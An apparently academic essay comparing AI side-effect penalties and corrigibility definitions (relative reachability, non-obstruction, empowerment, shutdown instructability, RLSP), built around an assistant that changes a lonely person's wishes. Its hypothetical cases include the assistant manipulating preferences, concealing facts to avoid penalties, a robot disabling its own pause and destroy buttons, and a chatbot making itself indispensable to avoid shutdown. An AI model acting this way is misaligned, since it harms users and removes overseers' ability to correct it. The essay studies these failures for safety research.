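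A system that people already rely on is in a similar position. Suppose the assistant keeps a lonely person company every evening. If it falls silent, the person soon wants the programme, so in this case a no-op leads from OO to OP. Under a one-step comparison with γᵣ at 0.9, the RR penalty for keeping them company as usual is 0.0475, because they remain in OO. The penalty for deliberately making them want the programme is 0, because silence would have had the same result.

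Krakovna and colleagues say that bad outcomes that would happen by default don't count as side effects, because the agent doesn't cause them. This reasoning works for an agent that enters a room where a vase is about to fall. It works less well for an assistant that someone has come to depend on, because the assistant's earlier behaviour is part of the reason its silence is harmful.

Armstrong and Levinstein, in a 2017 paper on low-impact AI, define inaction as the agent never having been switched on. This baseline would correctly attribute the person's dependence to the assistant. But after several years without the assistant, the person might have made other friends or moved to another city, and nobody can observe what they would then want. The earlier the point of comparison, the more the penalty depends on guesses about how the person's life would have gone.

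A reply to Krakovna's post on baselines proposes training a simpler policy to represent what normally happens, and using it as the baseline instead of the no-op. For the companion, that policy might hold an ordinary conversation without trying to persuade anyone. This avoids treating silence as normal, but if the ordinary conversation already pushes people gently towards the programme, that push becomes part of the baseline and is not penalised.

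Some systems have no obvious way to do nothing. A news feed, for example, has to show something first. In an example about clickbait, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as the no-op because a feed ranked by upvotes would probably show it by default, though they acknowledge that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. If a designer chose clickbait as the no-op instead, the penalty would apply to switching to news rather than to showing clickbait.

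## Counting only the returns the person would make

Whichever baseline a designer picks, relative reachability still counts returns that only the agent could make. The most direct fix is to count only the returns the person would make once the agent is idle.

### Putting the person's policy in the formula

Suppose the evaluator drops the maximum over the agent's policies and defines reachability as

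R_h(x; y) = E[γᵣ^N], with the agent idle throughout

N is now the number of steps before the person, behaving as they would from state x, brings about state y. The evaluator predicts the person's behavior rather than searching for the best policy. The penalty is still the average loss of reachability over all states. This variant is meant for analysis, and Krakovna and colleagues did not propose or test it.

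| Current state | What the person does once the agent is idle | States that come about | Undiscounted penalty against OO |
|---|---|---|---|
| OO | Stays at home | OO | 0 |
| PO | Goes home | PO, OO | 0 |
| OP | Enters the programme | OP, PP | 0.25 |
| PP | Stays in the programme | PP | 0.25 |

From OO, the person stays at home, so OO is the only state they reach. The penalty is therefore 0.25 if a change stops them from reaching OO and zero if it doesn't. Moving the person has no penalty, but changing their wish does, even before they have entered the programme. With γᵣ at 0.9, PO has a penalty of 0.025 because going home takes a step, and OP and PP still have 0.25. The original formula gave all three a penalty of 0.0475.

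This is enough to change what the assistant does. Suppose it earns 1 for every step that ends with the person in the programme, and the baseline stays at OO. If it changes the wish, it nets 1 − 0.25β per step. If it only moves the person, it earns 1 on every second step and incurs no penalty. Any β above 2 therefore makes the assistant leave the wish alone, but no β stops it from moving the person. Under the stepwise baseline, the penalty for changing the wish applies only once, so over 100 steps β has to exceed 200 to have the same effect.

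The penalty also no longer depends on how good the assistant is at restoring old wishes. It stays at 0.25 because an idle assistant restores nothing. For the same reason, a locked door counts as locked even if the assistant has the key.

### The same penalty for freeing someone

Suppose the person's wish for the programme is compulsive, and the assistant helps them want their old life again. This takes them from PP to PO. Without this help, they would have stayed in PP, but now they will leave and not come back. With PP as the baseline, the penalty is 0.25, the same as the assistant would incur for creating the compulsion.

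Weighting the states can distinguish the two cases. If all the weight is on OO, the penalty is 1 for drawing someone into the programme and 0 for getting them out. But in the clinic version, where O is a life of addiction, the same weights penalize recovery but not relapse. So the evaluator has to know which life is better before choosing the weights.

The formula gives a sensible result when the assistant helps a person get something they already want. In the clinic version, someone in OP is still living with addiction but wants treatment. If the assistant brings them in, they arrive in PP, where they would have gone anyway, so the penalty is zero with an inaction or stepwise baseline.

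Less obviously, the formula ignores options the person doesn't currently want. Someone in OO never visits the programme, so the assistant could close it down without penalty. Once it has changed their wish, it could also demolish their old home without adding to the penalty, since they weren't going back. Berlin withdrew his first definition of liberty for the same reason. An evaluator can partly fix this by adding the original relative reachability penalty to the new one, so that the agent also loses reward for destroying things it can't rebuild.

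The formula doesn't help Bob, the potential conspiracy theorist, either. The undiscounted penalty for influencing him is still zero, because he recovers whenever the system is idle.

Listing more possible wishes dilutes this penalty, as it does the original one. With ten wishes, the penalty for losing OO is only 0.05.

### Scoring the world by how others would fare in it

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, come close to this construction from another direction. They object that earlier penalties consider only how an agent's actions affect its own future abilities. In their basic setting, the agent acts alone until it finishes, and then others act in the world it leaves behind, following fixed policies. The designer supplies a set of value functions V, each giving the reward that somebody could expect from any final state, and a probability P(V) for each. When the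 agent finishes in state s′, it receives a bonus proportional to

Σ P(V) · V(s′)

The bonus rewards the agent for helping others as well as for not harming them. To discourage only harm, Alamdari and colleagues replace V(s′) with the smaller of V(s′) and V(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Another version uses the lowest V(s′) that any value function in the set gives.

To try this on the four-state case, suppose the person is equally likely to turn out to value the old life or the programme. Each step that ends in the place they value is worth 1, with a discount factor of 0.9. They still move according to the wish recorded in the state.

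| Final state | Value if they value the old life | Value if they value the programme | Average bonus | Bonus that discourages only harm, starting from OO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OO | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| PO | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| OP | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| PP | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 |

The average bonus is 5 everywhere, so it gives the agent no reason to leave the wish alone. The version that discourages only harm falls from 5 to 0 if the agent changes the wish and stays at 5 if it only moves the person. This is the same pattern as before, with the same drawback that freeing the person also loses 5 when the starting state is PP. The worst-case version is 0 in every state.

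The numbers depend on judging each state by a fixed set of preferences. If the evaluator instead used the preferences the person had in each state, every state would be worth 10 and the score would not reflect the change.

Alamdari and colleagues also point out that an agent may avoid finishing if it would be penalized for the state it leaves behind. They prove that it will finish if there is no discounting, its own reward is negative at every step, and some policy is certain to finish from any state. The pleasure programme gives the assistant a positive reward at every step, so this guarantee doesn't apply, and the assistant might never hand the world over. For an agent that acts alongside people, Alamdari and colleagues propose giving the agent a share of those people's expected reward at each step.

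### What turning on an AI does to a person's goals

Turner has proposed a related concept, non-obstruction, which concerns the human's abilities and not the agent's. An AI is non-obstructive for a set of goals S if turning it on leaves the human no worse off for any goal in the set:

V_P(on) ≥ V_P(off) for every goal P in S

V_P is the value the human could expect to achieve for goal P by following pol(P), the plan they would adopt if P were their goal. pol therefore reflects the limits of human intelligence. A machine that turns everything into paperclips obstructs almost every goal, while a calculator obstructs none.

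Turner connects this with manipulation. He would say an AI manipulates someone who asks for help choosing shoes if it steers them to buy blue ones whatever preferences they started with. This test works well on the four-state case.

| Assistant | Where people end up if they first wanted the old life | Where they end up if they first wanted the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Moves people but leaves their wishes alone | Old life | Programme |
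| Makes everyone want the programme | Programme | Programme |
| Makes everyone want the old life | Old life | Old life |

Only the assistant in the top row lets the outcome depend on the person's original wish.

Whether non-obstruction gives the same result depends on how the evaluator interprets pol. On one interpretation, the evaluator supplies the goal afresh and assumes that the person pursues it throughout. If they want their old life, they leave the programme each time the assistant pauses and still get what they want. Because the evaluator has assumed that the assistant can't change either goal, the assistant obstructs neither, and the evaluator doesn't record the loss of the goal itself.

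On the other interpretation, pol(P) includes everything that happens to someone who begins with goal P, such as being talked out of it. A person who wants their old life meets the assistant, changes their mind and stays in the programme. The outcome is worth 0 by their original goal. It would have been worth 1 if nobody had turned the assistant on, so the assistant is obstructive.

This is probably what Turner intends. His shoe example starts from the preferences the person had "to begin with", and he says manipulative agents obstruct people by tricking their policies. *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* also lists events that feel important even though no object has turned into a different one, including a pill that makes someone think murder is acceptable.

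But judging by the original goal also counts freeing someone from a compulsion as obstruction. The designer can avoid this by leaving the compulsive goal out of S, much as Turner allows for an AI that refuses to assist with torture. That again requires someone to decide which goals deserve protection.

A published critique of non-obstruction raises a different problem. Suppose people can't yet tell whether they want P or Q. Their current plan serves Q well but achieves only 40% of what they could get for P. An AI could tell them about a plan that works 99% as well for Q and much better for P. Strict non-obstruction forbids telling them because it would leave them slightly worse off if they want Q, so the AI might have to withhold useful information.

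Turner replied that he meant non-obstruction as a way to understand why people want to be able to correct an AI, not as a rule for choosing its actions. After further discussion, he and the critic agreed that the problem was real, and he suggested allowing a small margin. For example, the AI might have to preserve, for each goal, at least 98% of what people could achieve without the AI. This would permit the advice about P and Q, but it would still rule out freeing the person with the compulsion, since that loses 100% of the value of the compulsive goal.

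The critic also argued that the guarantee depends on how accurate the model of human behaviour is. If pol represents people as competent at pursuing their goals, an AI can satisfy the condition and still leave disastrous results for anyone less capable. Turner accepted that people can defeat their own purposes, but he thought pol was reasonable enough for the relevant goals in the real world. The assumption of competence matters greatly for persuasion, because an evaluator who assumes that people would see through the assistant's arguments would find no obstruction in the pleasure programme.

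### Giving people more control

Another approach rewards an agent for increasing what people can do. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, use empowerment, a measure of how much control someone's actions give them over where they end up:

E(s) = max I(A; S_T | s)

A is a sequence of T actions, and S_T is the state that follows. I is mutual information, the amount that knowing either A or S_T reduces uncertainty about the other. The maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions. If each action's result is certain, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the person can reach. Someone with two possible destinations has 1 bit, and someone locked in a room with nothing to do has 0.

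Du and colleagues assume that the person has a goal the agent doesn't know and may pursue it imperfectly. The agent earns its ordinary reward plus a multiple of the person's empowerment, without trying to guess the goal. In one test, heavy blocks trapped a simulated person in the middle of a grid, and the agent could move the blocks. An agent that tried to infer the goal from two candidates succeeded in all 100 trials when the true goal was among them, but in only 55% when it wasn't. An agent that maximized empowerment always succeeded, though the person took 4.8 steps on average, compared with 1.9 when the agent knew the goal.

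They also tested the idea on 20 people playing Lunar Lander, a difficult game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. A copilot, which couldn't see the landing site, adjusted the player's controls. Exact empowerment takes too long to compute, so the copilot received a bonus based on how widely the lander's position varied across ten random simulations. Players landed successfully in 33% of games with this copilot and 17% with one trained without the bonus. But when the bonus was too large, the copilot tended to override the player and hover, which kept the lander stable but prevented it from landing.

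In the four-state case, suppose the person can choose to stay or leave in the next step. They can reach two places from any of the four states, so their empowerment is always 1 bit, and changing the wish doesn't affect it. The formula has replaced the agent's best policy with a maximum over the person's possible actions, but it still doesn't use the actions they would choose. Du and colleagues say that the distribution of actions in the formula never generates behaviour. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) illustrates this with two agents in locked rooms. The one with a key has more empowerment, even if it never chooses to leave.

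Empowerment can therefore detect that a door has been locked, but not that the person has stopped wanting to go through it. Maximizing empowerment can also work against what the person still wants. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), which develops a faster way to learn such assistance, describes this as perhaps its main risk, because pursuing one goal may limit a person's capacity to pursue others. An assistant that maximizes empowerment might discourage someone from taking religious vows or moving to a remote island, however much they wanted to. The paper also warns of reward hacking if the agent can restrict the information in its own observations.

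*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* reports that assisting a user can reduce a bystander's empowerment. In the case of the pleasure programme, an assistant might give its user a wider choice of activities by taking up the time of the friends who used to visit.

### Power over many possible goals

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, address several of these problems with a more detailed measure. They assume that a person's goals can change at any time, and their robot forms no beliefs about which goals the person actually has. Instead, it considers a wide set of possible goals and calculates

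W_h(s) = log₂ Σ V_h(s, g)^ζ

V_h(s, g) is the probability that person h would achieve goal g from state s if they had that goal. An exponent ζ above 1 makes reliable choices count for more. When ζ is 2, a choice between two certain outcomes gives the person 1 bit of power, and a choice between two coin tosses gives 0.

Unlike empowerment, V_h is based on how the robot plans to act and on a model of human behaviour that includes mistakes and habits. A return that needs the robot's help therefore counts only to the extent that the robot would give that help. In this model, the person chooses actions expecting the robot to do the worst thing it hasn't ruled out, which gives the robot a reason to make binding commitments.

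Whether this measure registers a changed wish depends on where the evaluator puts it in the model. If the wish is a goal, it has no effect on W_h, because the robot considers both goals in every state and the person could achieve either. If the wish is a habit, it can reduce the person's power. Suppose there are two possible goals, being in the old life or in the programme after the next step. With probability ν the person stays put out of habit, and otherwise they pursue their goal successfully. With ζ at 2,

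W_h = log₂(1 + (1 − ν)²)

If ν is 0.1 at home and 0.9 in the programme, power falls from about 0.86 bits to 0.01. Breaking the habit restores it. This is an advantage over the person's-policy penalty, because the robot now gains from freeing someone and loses from trapping them. It also works in the clinic version if addiction is the stronger habit.

But the evaluator has to distinguish a compulsion from a sincere preference. If someone likes the programme, can leave easily and would leave if they wanted to, ν needn't rise. The robot could then replace their old wish without reducing their power. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that habits, and the weight given to them, are among the few parts of their model that require an understanding of meaning as well as of cause and effect.

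The formula for combining several people's power gives more weight to those with little. With the chosen setting, no increase for one person who already has at least 1 bit can offset another person's drop from 1 bit to 0. This gives bystanders some protection, although increases for enough other people could still outweigh the loss.

The experimental evidence is limited to a small gridworld with one robot and one simulated human behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. Heitzig and Potham also analyzed several more troubling cases theoretically.

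In one, the robot can give a person a pill that puts them in a permanent coma. Having the pill adds to the person's options, but taking it removes nearly all of them. For a robot that gives weight to the distant future and a person with about 100 options, Heitzig and Potham calculate that the robot provides the pill only if the person's chance of taking it at each step is below roughly one in a million. Someone who sincerely wants the pill would therefore never get it. Such a robot would probably also withhold the pleasure programme from people who wanted it, if it expected them never to leave.

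In another example, the robot decides whether its own pause and destroy buttons should work. It usually leaves the pause button working and disables the destroy button, because a destroyed robot can't help anyone. It may disable both if it estimates that it greatly increases the person's power. The formula counts the robot's help as part of the person's power, so a robot that rates its help highly has a reason to resist the person.

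### Preserving what people think they can get

A commenter on *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* objects to basing a penalty on people's prospects as they see them. The commenter writes that aiming to preserve the expected utility people believe they can attain "leads directly to deceit". Someone who wants to make ghosts happy may believe that certain rituals do so. Preserving that person's expected utility means preserving the belief, whether or not ghosts exist.

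Turner agreed, and gave another example in which a person is about to drive off a cliff and would realize it if they kept thinking. The realization would lower their estimate of what they can attain, so the AI distracts them. He concluded that the mathematics of attainable utility wasn't yet good enough to use as an explicit objective, a problem AUP was meant to get around.

The assistant has many opportunities for this kind of deceit in the pleasure programme example. Suppose it lets the person's flat to someone else while they are visiting the programme. The person still wants their old life, which they value at 1 per step, so with a discount factor of 0.9 they estimate its value at 10. If the assistant tells them about the flat, their estimate falls to 0, and a penalty on reductions in that estimate is 10. If the assistant keeps the letting secret, the estimate doesn't change and the penalty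 is 0.

The person's-policy formula avoids this mistake because it uses beliefs to predict what the person will do but measures where they actually end up. Someone who sets off for a flat they no longer have doesn't get back to OO, whatever they believed when they left. An evaluator who estimated reachability by asking people whether they could go home could still make the mistake.

Heitzig and Potham similarly distinguish the person's estimate of their chances from the robot's, and use the robot's to calculate power. This removes the direct reward for making people overconfident, but false beliefs can still increase power by changing what people do. In one example, two people each choose whether to cooperate. If they have correct beliefs about each other, one cooperates and the other defects, and their chances of success are 1/3 and 1. If each wrongly expects the other to defect, both cooperate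 and each has a 3/4 chance. With the settings from the gridworld experiment, the robot chooses to deceive them because its reward is about −4.0 if it does and −12.6 if it doesn't.

Heitzig and Potham suggest reducing this incentive by penalizing the gap between how people expect others to behave and how the robot predicts they will. That would discourage lies about other people, but not lies about what the person's own old life was like.

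## Keeping the person disposed to object to harm

The person's-policy formula penalises an assistant equally for locking the programme's exit and for making the person not want to leave. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) separates these two failures. The agent may ignore an instruction to stop, or the person may never give one even though stopping would be better for them.

In their model, which they call a shutdown problem, the agent makes two decisions. The first can affect the person's request, H, where H = 0 is a request to shut down. The second can affect whether the agent shuts down, S, where S = 0 means that the agent and any agents it created have shut down. S affects the person's utility, U, where 0 is neutral. A policy is beneficial if E[U] ≥ 0.

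### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt call a policy shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions. U₀ is the utility the person would get if the agent shut down, and pa is the information the person has when deciding whether to ask for a shutdown.

- Obedience: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. If the person asks the agent to shut down, it always does.
- Vigilance: if E[U | pa] < E[U₀ | pa], then H = 0. The person asks for shutdown whenever they can expect to be worse off if the agent continues. The policy has to ensure this with probability 1.
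- Caution: E[U₀] ≥ 0. Shutting the agent down does not leave the person below the neutral level, on average.

The notation do(H = 0) means that the evaluator sets the person's request to "shut down" in the model, whether or not the person would ever make it. Carey and Everitt also define a weaker version, in which the agent only has to obey requests that people actually make. An assistant that disconnected its off-switch once nobody wanted to use it would pass only the weaker test.

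Caution closes a loophole in which an agent could make itself so indispensable that shutting it down would do more harm than letting it continue. Even a vigilant person would then have no reason to ask for a shutdown.

The expectations in the vigilance condition depend on what the agent will actually do, not on what the person believes it will do. A person the agent has misled about its plans can therefore fail to be vigilant even if their decision makes sense given their beliefs. The condition allows unnecessary shutdown requests, so a person who always asks for shutdown is vigilant no matter how little they know.

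The paper's main example is a chatbot trained to maximize the time a person spends talking to it. The person either values the conversation (l = 1) or doesn't (l = 0), with equal probability. If the chatbot doesn't manipulate them, their request matches their values, so h = l. If it does, the request is reversed. The chatbot then decides whether to continue (s = 1) or shut down (s = 0), and the person's utility is

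u = s(2l − 1)

This is 1 if the chatbot continues a conversation the person values, −1 if it continues one they don't value, and 0 if it shuts down. Carey and Everitt discuss the first two policies in this table. The other two show what happens when only one condition fails and the chatbot doesn't compensate for the failure.

| Policy | Obedient? | Is the person vigilant? | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
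| Respect and obey | Yes | Yes | 1/2 |
| Manipulate and invert the request | No | Yes | 1/2 |
| Manipulate and obey | Yes | No | −1/2 |
| Respect but never shut down | No | Yes | 0 |

The manipulate-and-invert policy reverses the person's request and then does the opposite of what they ask. The two reversals cancel out, so the chatbot shuts down exactly when the person would want it to. The person still counts as vigilant because they never need to make a request. But if the evaluator sets the request to "shut down", the chatbot continues, so it is not obedient.

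Manipulate-and-obey is closest to the pleasure programme. The chatbot follows every instruction, but the person is worse off because the chatbot has changed which instructions they give.

### Why the three conditions guarantee a benefit

Carey and Everitt prove that every shutdown-instructable policy is beneficial. The proof divides the situations the person might face into those where continuing is worse for them than shutdown and those where it isn't.

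If continuing is worse, vigilance means that the person asks for shutdown, and obedience means that the agent complies. Their expected utility is then exactly E[U₀ | pa]. If continuing isn't worse, their expected utility is at least E[U₀ | pa] whatever they ask for. (If they ask unnecessarily, the agent shuts down and the two are equal.) Averaging over all situations gives

E[U] ≥ E[U₀] ≥ 0

where the second inequality is the caution condition.

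The proof only needs the agent to shut down in the right situations, and it doesn't use the request as evidence of what the person values. An agent that shuts down without being asked can therefore also be beneficial. Carey and Everitt call an agent shutdown aligned if it shuts down with probability 1 whenever continuing is worse for the person in expectation. Any policy that is both shutdown aligned and cautious is beneficial. This appeals to a designer who can't supervise an agent constantly, but it also covers manipulate-and-invert.

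The two kinds of policy differ visibly when the person's values change. Suppose the person mainly wants the chatbot to follow instructions. Manipulate-and-invert then has an expected utility of −1, compared with 0 for shutdown, because the chatbot disobeys every time. Carey and Everitt use this to show that a shutdown-aligned policy can be obstructive, in a version of Turner's sense of the word.

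They also prove that a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive for every change in the person's utility and behaviour that preserves vigilance. To show that a non-obstructive policy must be obedient and ensure vigilance, they take a policy that sometimes disobeys or sometimes leaves the person without vigilance, and construct a utility function under which the lapse does as much harm as they like. This is why the definition requires probability 1.

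The theorem covers people who change their minds only if they still object when they should, so it doesn't cover the assistant's effect, which is to make people stop objecting to things that harm them. Carey and Everitt also compare continuing with shutting down at the time of the request, whereas Turner compares turning an AI on with leaving it off. An agent that does irreparable damage before anyone can object may therefore pass Carey and Everitt's version of non-obstruction, because shutting it down no longer helps, and then only caution rules the policy out.

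### The four-state case

Suppose the assistant takes someone from OO to PP and then waits for a request. If they ask it to shut down, it closes the programme and they go home, so the assistant is obedient. The programme is worth −1 by their old preferences and 1 by their new ones, and home is worth 0 by both.

In PP, the person doesn't ask for shutdown. By their old preferences they should, because continuing is worth −1 and shutdown is worth 0, so the assistant has destroyed their vigilance. By their new preferences, continuing is worth more than shutdown, so they are vigilant and the assistant is shutdown instructable.

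This depends on shutdown closing the programme. In the original four-state case, the programme keeps running while the assistant is idle. The table compares the two kinds of shutdown.

| What shutdown does | Preferences that define utility | Value of continuing | Value of shutdown | Condition that fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closes the programme | Old | −1 | 0 | Vigilance |
| Closes the programme | New | 1 | 0 | None |
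| Leaves the assistant idle | Old | −1 | −1 | Caution |
| Leaves the assistant idle | New | 1 | 1 | None |

In the third row, the person counts as vigilant because they lose nothing by staying silent, since shutdown wouldn't get them home. The assistant fails because it can no longer be shut down without harm, which an evaluator who checked only obedience and vigilance would miss. But a policy with negative expected utility can't meet all three conditions, so at least one must fail whenever the old preferences define utility.

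An assistant that only moves the person does better. In PO the person wants to go home, so they ask for shutdown and get it. They lose only the time they spend in the programme before asking. As in the person's-policy formula, the assistant's ability to restore old wishes doesn't improve its score unless it would actually restore them.

Vigilance also avoids one weakness of that formula, which penalised removing a compulsion as much as creating one. If the evaluator ranks home above the programme, an assistant that helps someone in PP want to leave restores their vigilance. In the clinic version, the evaluator would use the opposite ranking. The definition allows either ranking but doesn't determine which is right.

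The chatbot example avoids this difficulty because a coin toss settles the person's values before the chatbot acts, so manipulation changes what they ask for but not what is good for them. An evaluator can model the pleasure programme the same way, treating the old wish as the person's values and the new one as a distorted request. But the general definition also lets the agent's first decision change the person's values. If utility follows those changes, an assistant can pass the test by changing the person's wish so thoroughly that they have nothing left to object to. The test therefore needs a standard of benefit that the assistant can't alter, and choosing one means deciding which preferences to measure benefit by.

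### Manipulation that comes with benefits

Even with a fixed standard, the three conditions don't rule out all manipulation. Carey and Everitt say that a cautious agent that ensures vigilance can't avoid shutdown by threatening people, deceiving them or withholding information. The agent can still influence people's mood, their preferences, or their instructions about anything other than shutdown, as long as it does enough good to make up for the harm. Their example is an agent that cures cancer and manipulates a human into giving it more computing power.

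Suppose the assistant makes someone want the programme, a change worth −1 by their old preferences, and also relieves a painful illness, which is worth 3 to them. If the relief lasts only while the assistant is running, continuing is worth 2 and shutdown is worth 0, so a vigilant person needn't object. The assistant could have relieved the illness without making them want the programme, which would have been worth 3, but the definition compares continuing only with shutdown.

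A capable assistant can change people more than a less capable one can, because it can offer more benefits in exchange. A side-effect penalty would still apply to the changed wish. If the evaluator wants to prevent the change even when the person gains overall, vigilance can't replace the penalty.

An agent might also manipulate someone into being vigilant, which the definition again allows if the benefits outweigh the harm. Carey and Everitt contrast this with a 2015 account of corrigibility by Nate Soares and colleagues, in which an agent must not attempt to manipulate or deceive its programmers. That condition concerns the agent's intentions, whereas shutdown instructability concerns its behaviour and the consequences, so an evaluator can test for it without access to the agent's internals. Good intentions also don't count in favour of an assistant that changes someone's wish by accident.

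They also note that the definition applies to an agent together with a particular person in a particular interaction. Testing an assistant with confident, well-informed people would not show whether it leaves a lonely or suggestible person vigilant.

### Approximating vigilance in practice

Vigilance and caution both depend on the person's true utility function. Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that maximizes the agent's reward subject to all three conditions, which works by construction if some policy meets them. But they acknowledge that a designer who had the utility function could simply build an agent to maximize it. The person's ability to correct the agent is most valuable when the designer has got that function wrong.

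They suggest several ways to get closer to vigilance without it. AI advisers could debate a plan's merits, the agent could learn to explain its consequences to the human, and interpretability tools could help detect lies. These would help someone who fails to object because they don't know what the assistant is doing, but would help much less in PP, where the person could hear a complete and accurate account of the programme and still want to stay. Explanations are more useful in OO, before the person's wish has changed.

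Another suggestion is to remove the agent's incentive to influence the request. With utility indifference, for example, the agent receives compensation for being shut down, so it gains nothing by preventing a request. Carey and Everitt prove that this gives a weakly shutdown-instructable policy only under strong assumptions, including that an agent indifferent to requests will leave the person vigilant. The pleasure programme violates that assumption, because even an assistant indifferent to shutdown would change the person's wish in order to keep them there.

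The suggested methods for caution are attainable utility preservation and the future-task method. Both give the assistant credit for being able to restore the person's old wish, but it can't do that once it has shut down. In the third row of the table, where caution fails, the undiscounted future-task method gives no penalty. A designer who used this method as a substitute for caution would have to calculate reachability with the assistant switched off.

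People also can't watch an agent all the time. *The Oversight Game* (2025) models when to apply human oversight if the capacity for it is limited, without trying to learn the human's preferences. With the pleasure programme, the best time for oversight is before the assistant changes the person's wish, because a person who reviews its conduct afterwards may approve of all of it.

Ensuring vigilance with probability 1 is probably infeasible, but an evaluator could test for a weaker property. They might list a few outcomes that are bad by any plausible standard, such as losing contact with one's family, and check whether people who have used the assistant still object to those outcomes as readily as people who haven't. This test would detect an assistant that had made people indifferent to the listed harms, but it wouldn't settle whether the programme is good for anyone.

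### Later definitions of corrigibility

Later work has made more progress on obedience than on vigilance. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, calls a goal corrigible if the agent's best actions would stay the same even if proper requests to update the goal had no effect. Such an agent has no reason to prevent an update. Hudson shows how to convert a large class of goals into corrigible ones, using the reward

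R_C(s, aᵢ) = Q(s, a₀) + δ · 1[i = 1]

Each action includes a choice to reject updates (i = 0) or accept them (i = 1). Q(s, a₀) is the long-run value of taking the action and rejecting updates, measured under the original goal. The agent receives this value whether it rejects or accepts updates, plus a small bonus δ for accepting. It considers only the immediate reward, so it gains nothing by protecting its goal for later.

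In a gridworld, the agent had to disable a tile that sent improper shutdown commands but leave alone a tile that sent proper ones. Agents trained with the transformation usually did this, while agents trained with the alternatives almost never did. In a second test, an update changed which fruit the agent should pick. Agents trained with the transformation came closest to the intended behaviour, although a large reward for being updated also worked well.

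After the transformation, the assistant acts as it would under the original goal, except when deciding whether to accept updates. If the original goal is to maximize time in the pleasure programme, the assistant still changes the person's wish. It will accept any update, but the person then has no reason to request one. Hudson says that the method covers only the first of Carey and Everitt's conditions and that designers can address vigilance and caution through the goal they transform. That brings back the problem of specifying what is good for the person.

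Hudson discusses changes in preferences, but as a reason to update an agent. Developers might change their minds after deployment, perhaps because an AI has helped moral philosophers make progress. The definition rules out changing someone's wishes to avoid an update, but not changing them for another reason. The person in the programme is better protected if a separate developer sends the updates, since the assistant may have left that developer's preferences alone. Even then, an agent may do permanent damage before an update arrives, as Hudson acknowledges.

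*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an agent five separate objectives, weighted so that the earlier ones take priority: deferring to the human, preserving access to the off-switch, telling the truth, limiting its impact, and doing its task. The agent proposes each action and waits for approval. Waiting for approval helps in OO because the person could refuse a proposal to change their wish. But the assistant can also send messages with its proposals, and these only have to be true. A long series of true but one-sided messages might change the wish before the assistant proposes anything the person would refuse.

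The objective for the off-switch has the same weakness as reachability. It counts the switch as working if the agent would shut down after a human said "off", so the agent is not penalized for changing whether anyone would say it. The limit on impact is more promising. It compares the agent's beliefs about a set of auxiliary quantities before and after an action, and a designer could include in that set whether the person wants their old life. The penalty would then apply even if the assistant could restore that wish. But this model assumes that doing nothing leaves the state unchanged, so the penalty would also apply if the person changed their own mind during that step.

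Nayebi proves that an agent with these objectives gives the human a net benefit, but the proof assumes vigilance and caution. He also proves that neither corrigibility nor net benefit implies the other. An assistant that waits for approval from someone who now approves of everything could be corrigible and still harm them.

Other definitions do not require vigilance. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes shutdown instructability as stronger than its own definition, which allows an agent to influence the shutdown decision improperly as long as it shuts down later. Under that definition, someone might spend years in the programme before the agent shuts down.

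*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops a rule, found in many definitions, that forbids an agent from causing its own shutdown. Its reason is that an agent may be right to encourage shutdown if its actions would lead to catastrophe. The change would also help someone already in PP, because an assistant that restored the person's old wish might cause its own shutdown. The paper still requires the agent not to try to prevent shutdown requests in specified circumstances. But an assistant that changed someone's wish only to keep them in the programme might not be trying to prevent a request, even if the person never made one again.

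## Judging the change by preferences held at a chosen time

The vigilance condition requires a standard of benefit that the assistant can't alter. The obvious candidate is what the person wanted before the assistant arrived. If the designer records those preferences once and uses them to score everything afterwards, the assistant can't raise its score by getting the person to approve of what it does.

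### Inferring preferences from the starting state

A designer could ask people what they want before switching the assistant on, but people rarely mention what they take for granted. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, look for these unstated preferences in the environment, which people have usually arranged to suit themselves. If a fragile vase is still intact in the middle of a busy room, people have probably been walking around it.

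Their algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), uses a model of a person, Alice, who acted for T steps before the robot arrived. Alice's reward in each state is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of broken vases. She nearly always takes the best action when it is much better than the others, and acts almost at random when they are about equally good. For any set of weights w, the model gives the probability that she would have left the world in the state s₀ that the robot finds:

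p(s₀ | w) = Σ p(τ | w)

The sum covers every history τ of T steps that ends in s₀. RLSP searches for the weights that best explain s₀, given a prior over the weights. The robot then maximizes the inferred reward plus a multiple of the reward Alice specified.

Shah and colleagues tested this in small gridworlds. In one, the robot had to reach a purple door while a toy train ran along a track. The train would break if the robot stepped on it. RLSP gave broken trains a negative weight and gave the train's position no weight, because the position did not help explain s₀. The robot reached the door without touching the train. An agent penalized for any change in the features of the starting state immediately broke the train to keep it in place.

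Relative reachability (RR) also avoided damaging the train, but it did worse when the train needed batteries. Alice had started with two batteries and had one left, and the train was running, so RLSP inferred that she wanted it to run. The RLSP robot delivered the remaining battery even when its stated task didn't mention the train. The RR agent treated using up the battery as a side effect and let the train stop.

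RLSP failed in a room where the vase was far from any route Alice would have taken but on the robot's route. Alice wouldn't have broken the vase whether or not she cared about it, so its survival was no evidence that she did. RLSP inferred a weight close to zero, and the robot broke the vase. The RR agent avoided it. Shah and colleagues then replaced Alice's known starting position with a uniform distribution over all starting states. Her shortest path from some of those states would have run through the vase, so its survival was again evidence that she cared about it, and the robot avoided it.

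A newly opened pleasure programme raises the same problem as the distant vase. Someone who has spent forty years at home has shown that they prefer home to the options available then, but not that they prefer it to a programme that opened last week. Considering more starting positions doesn't help, because the programme didn't exist in any of them.

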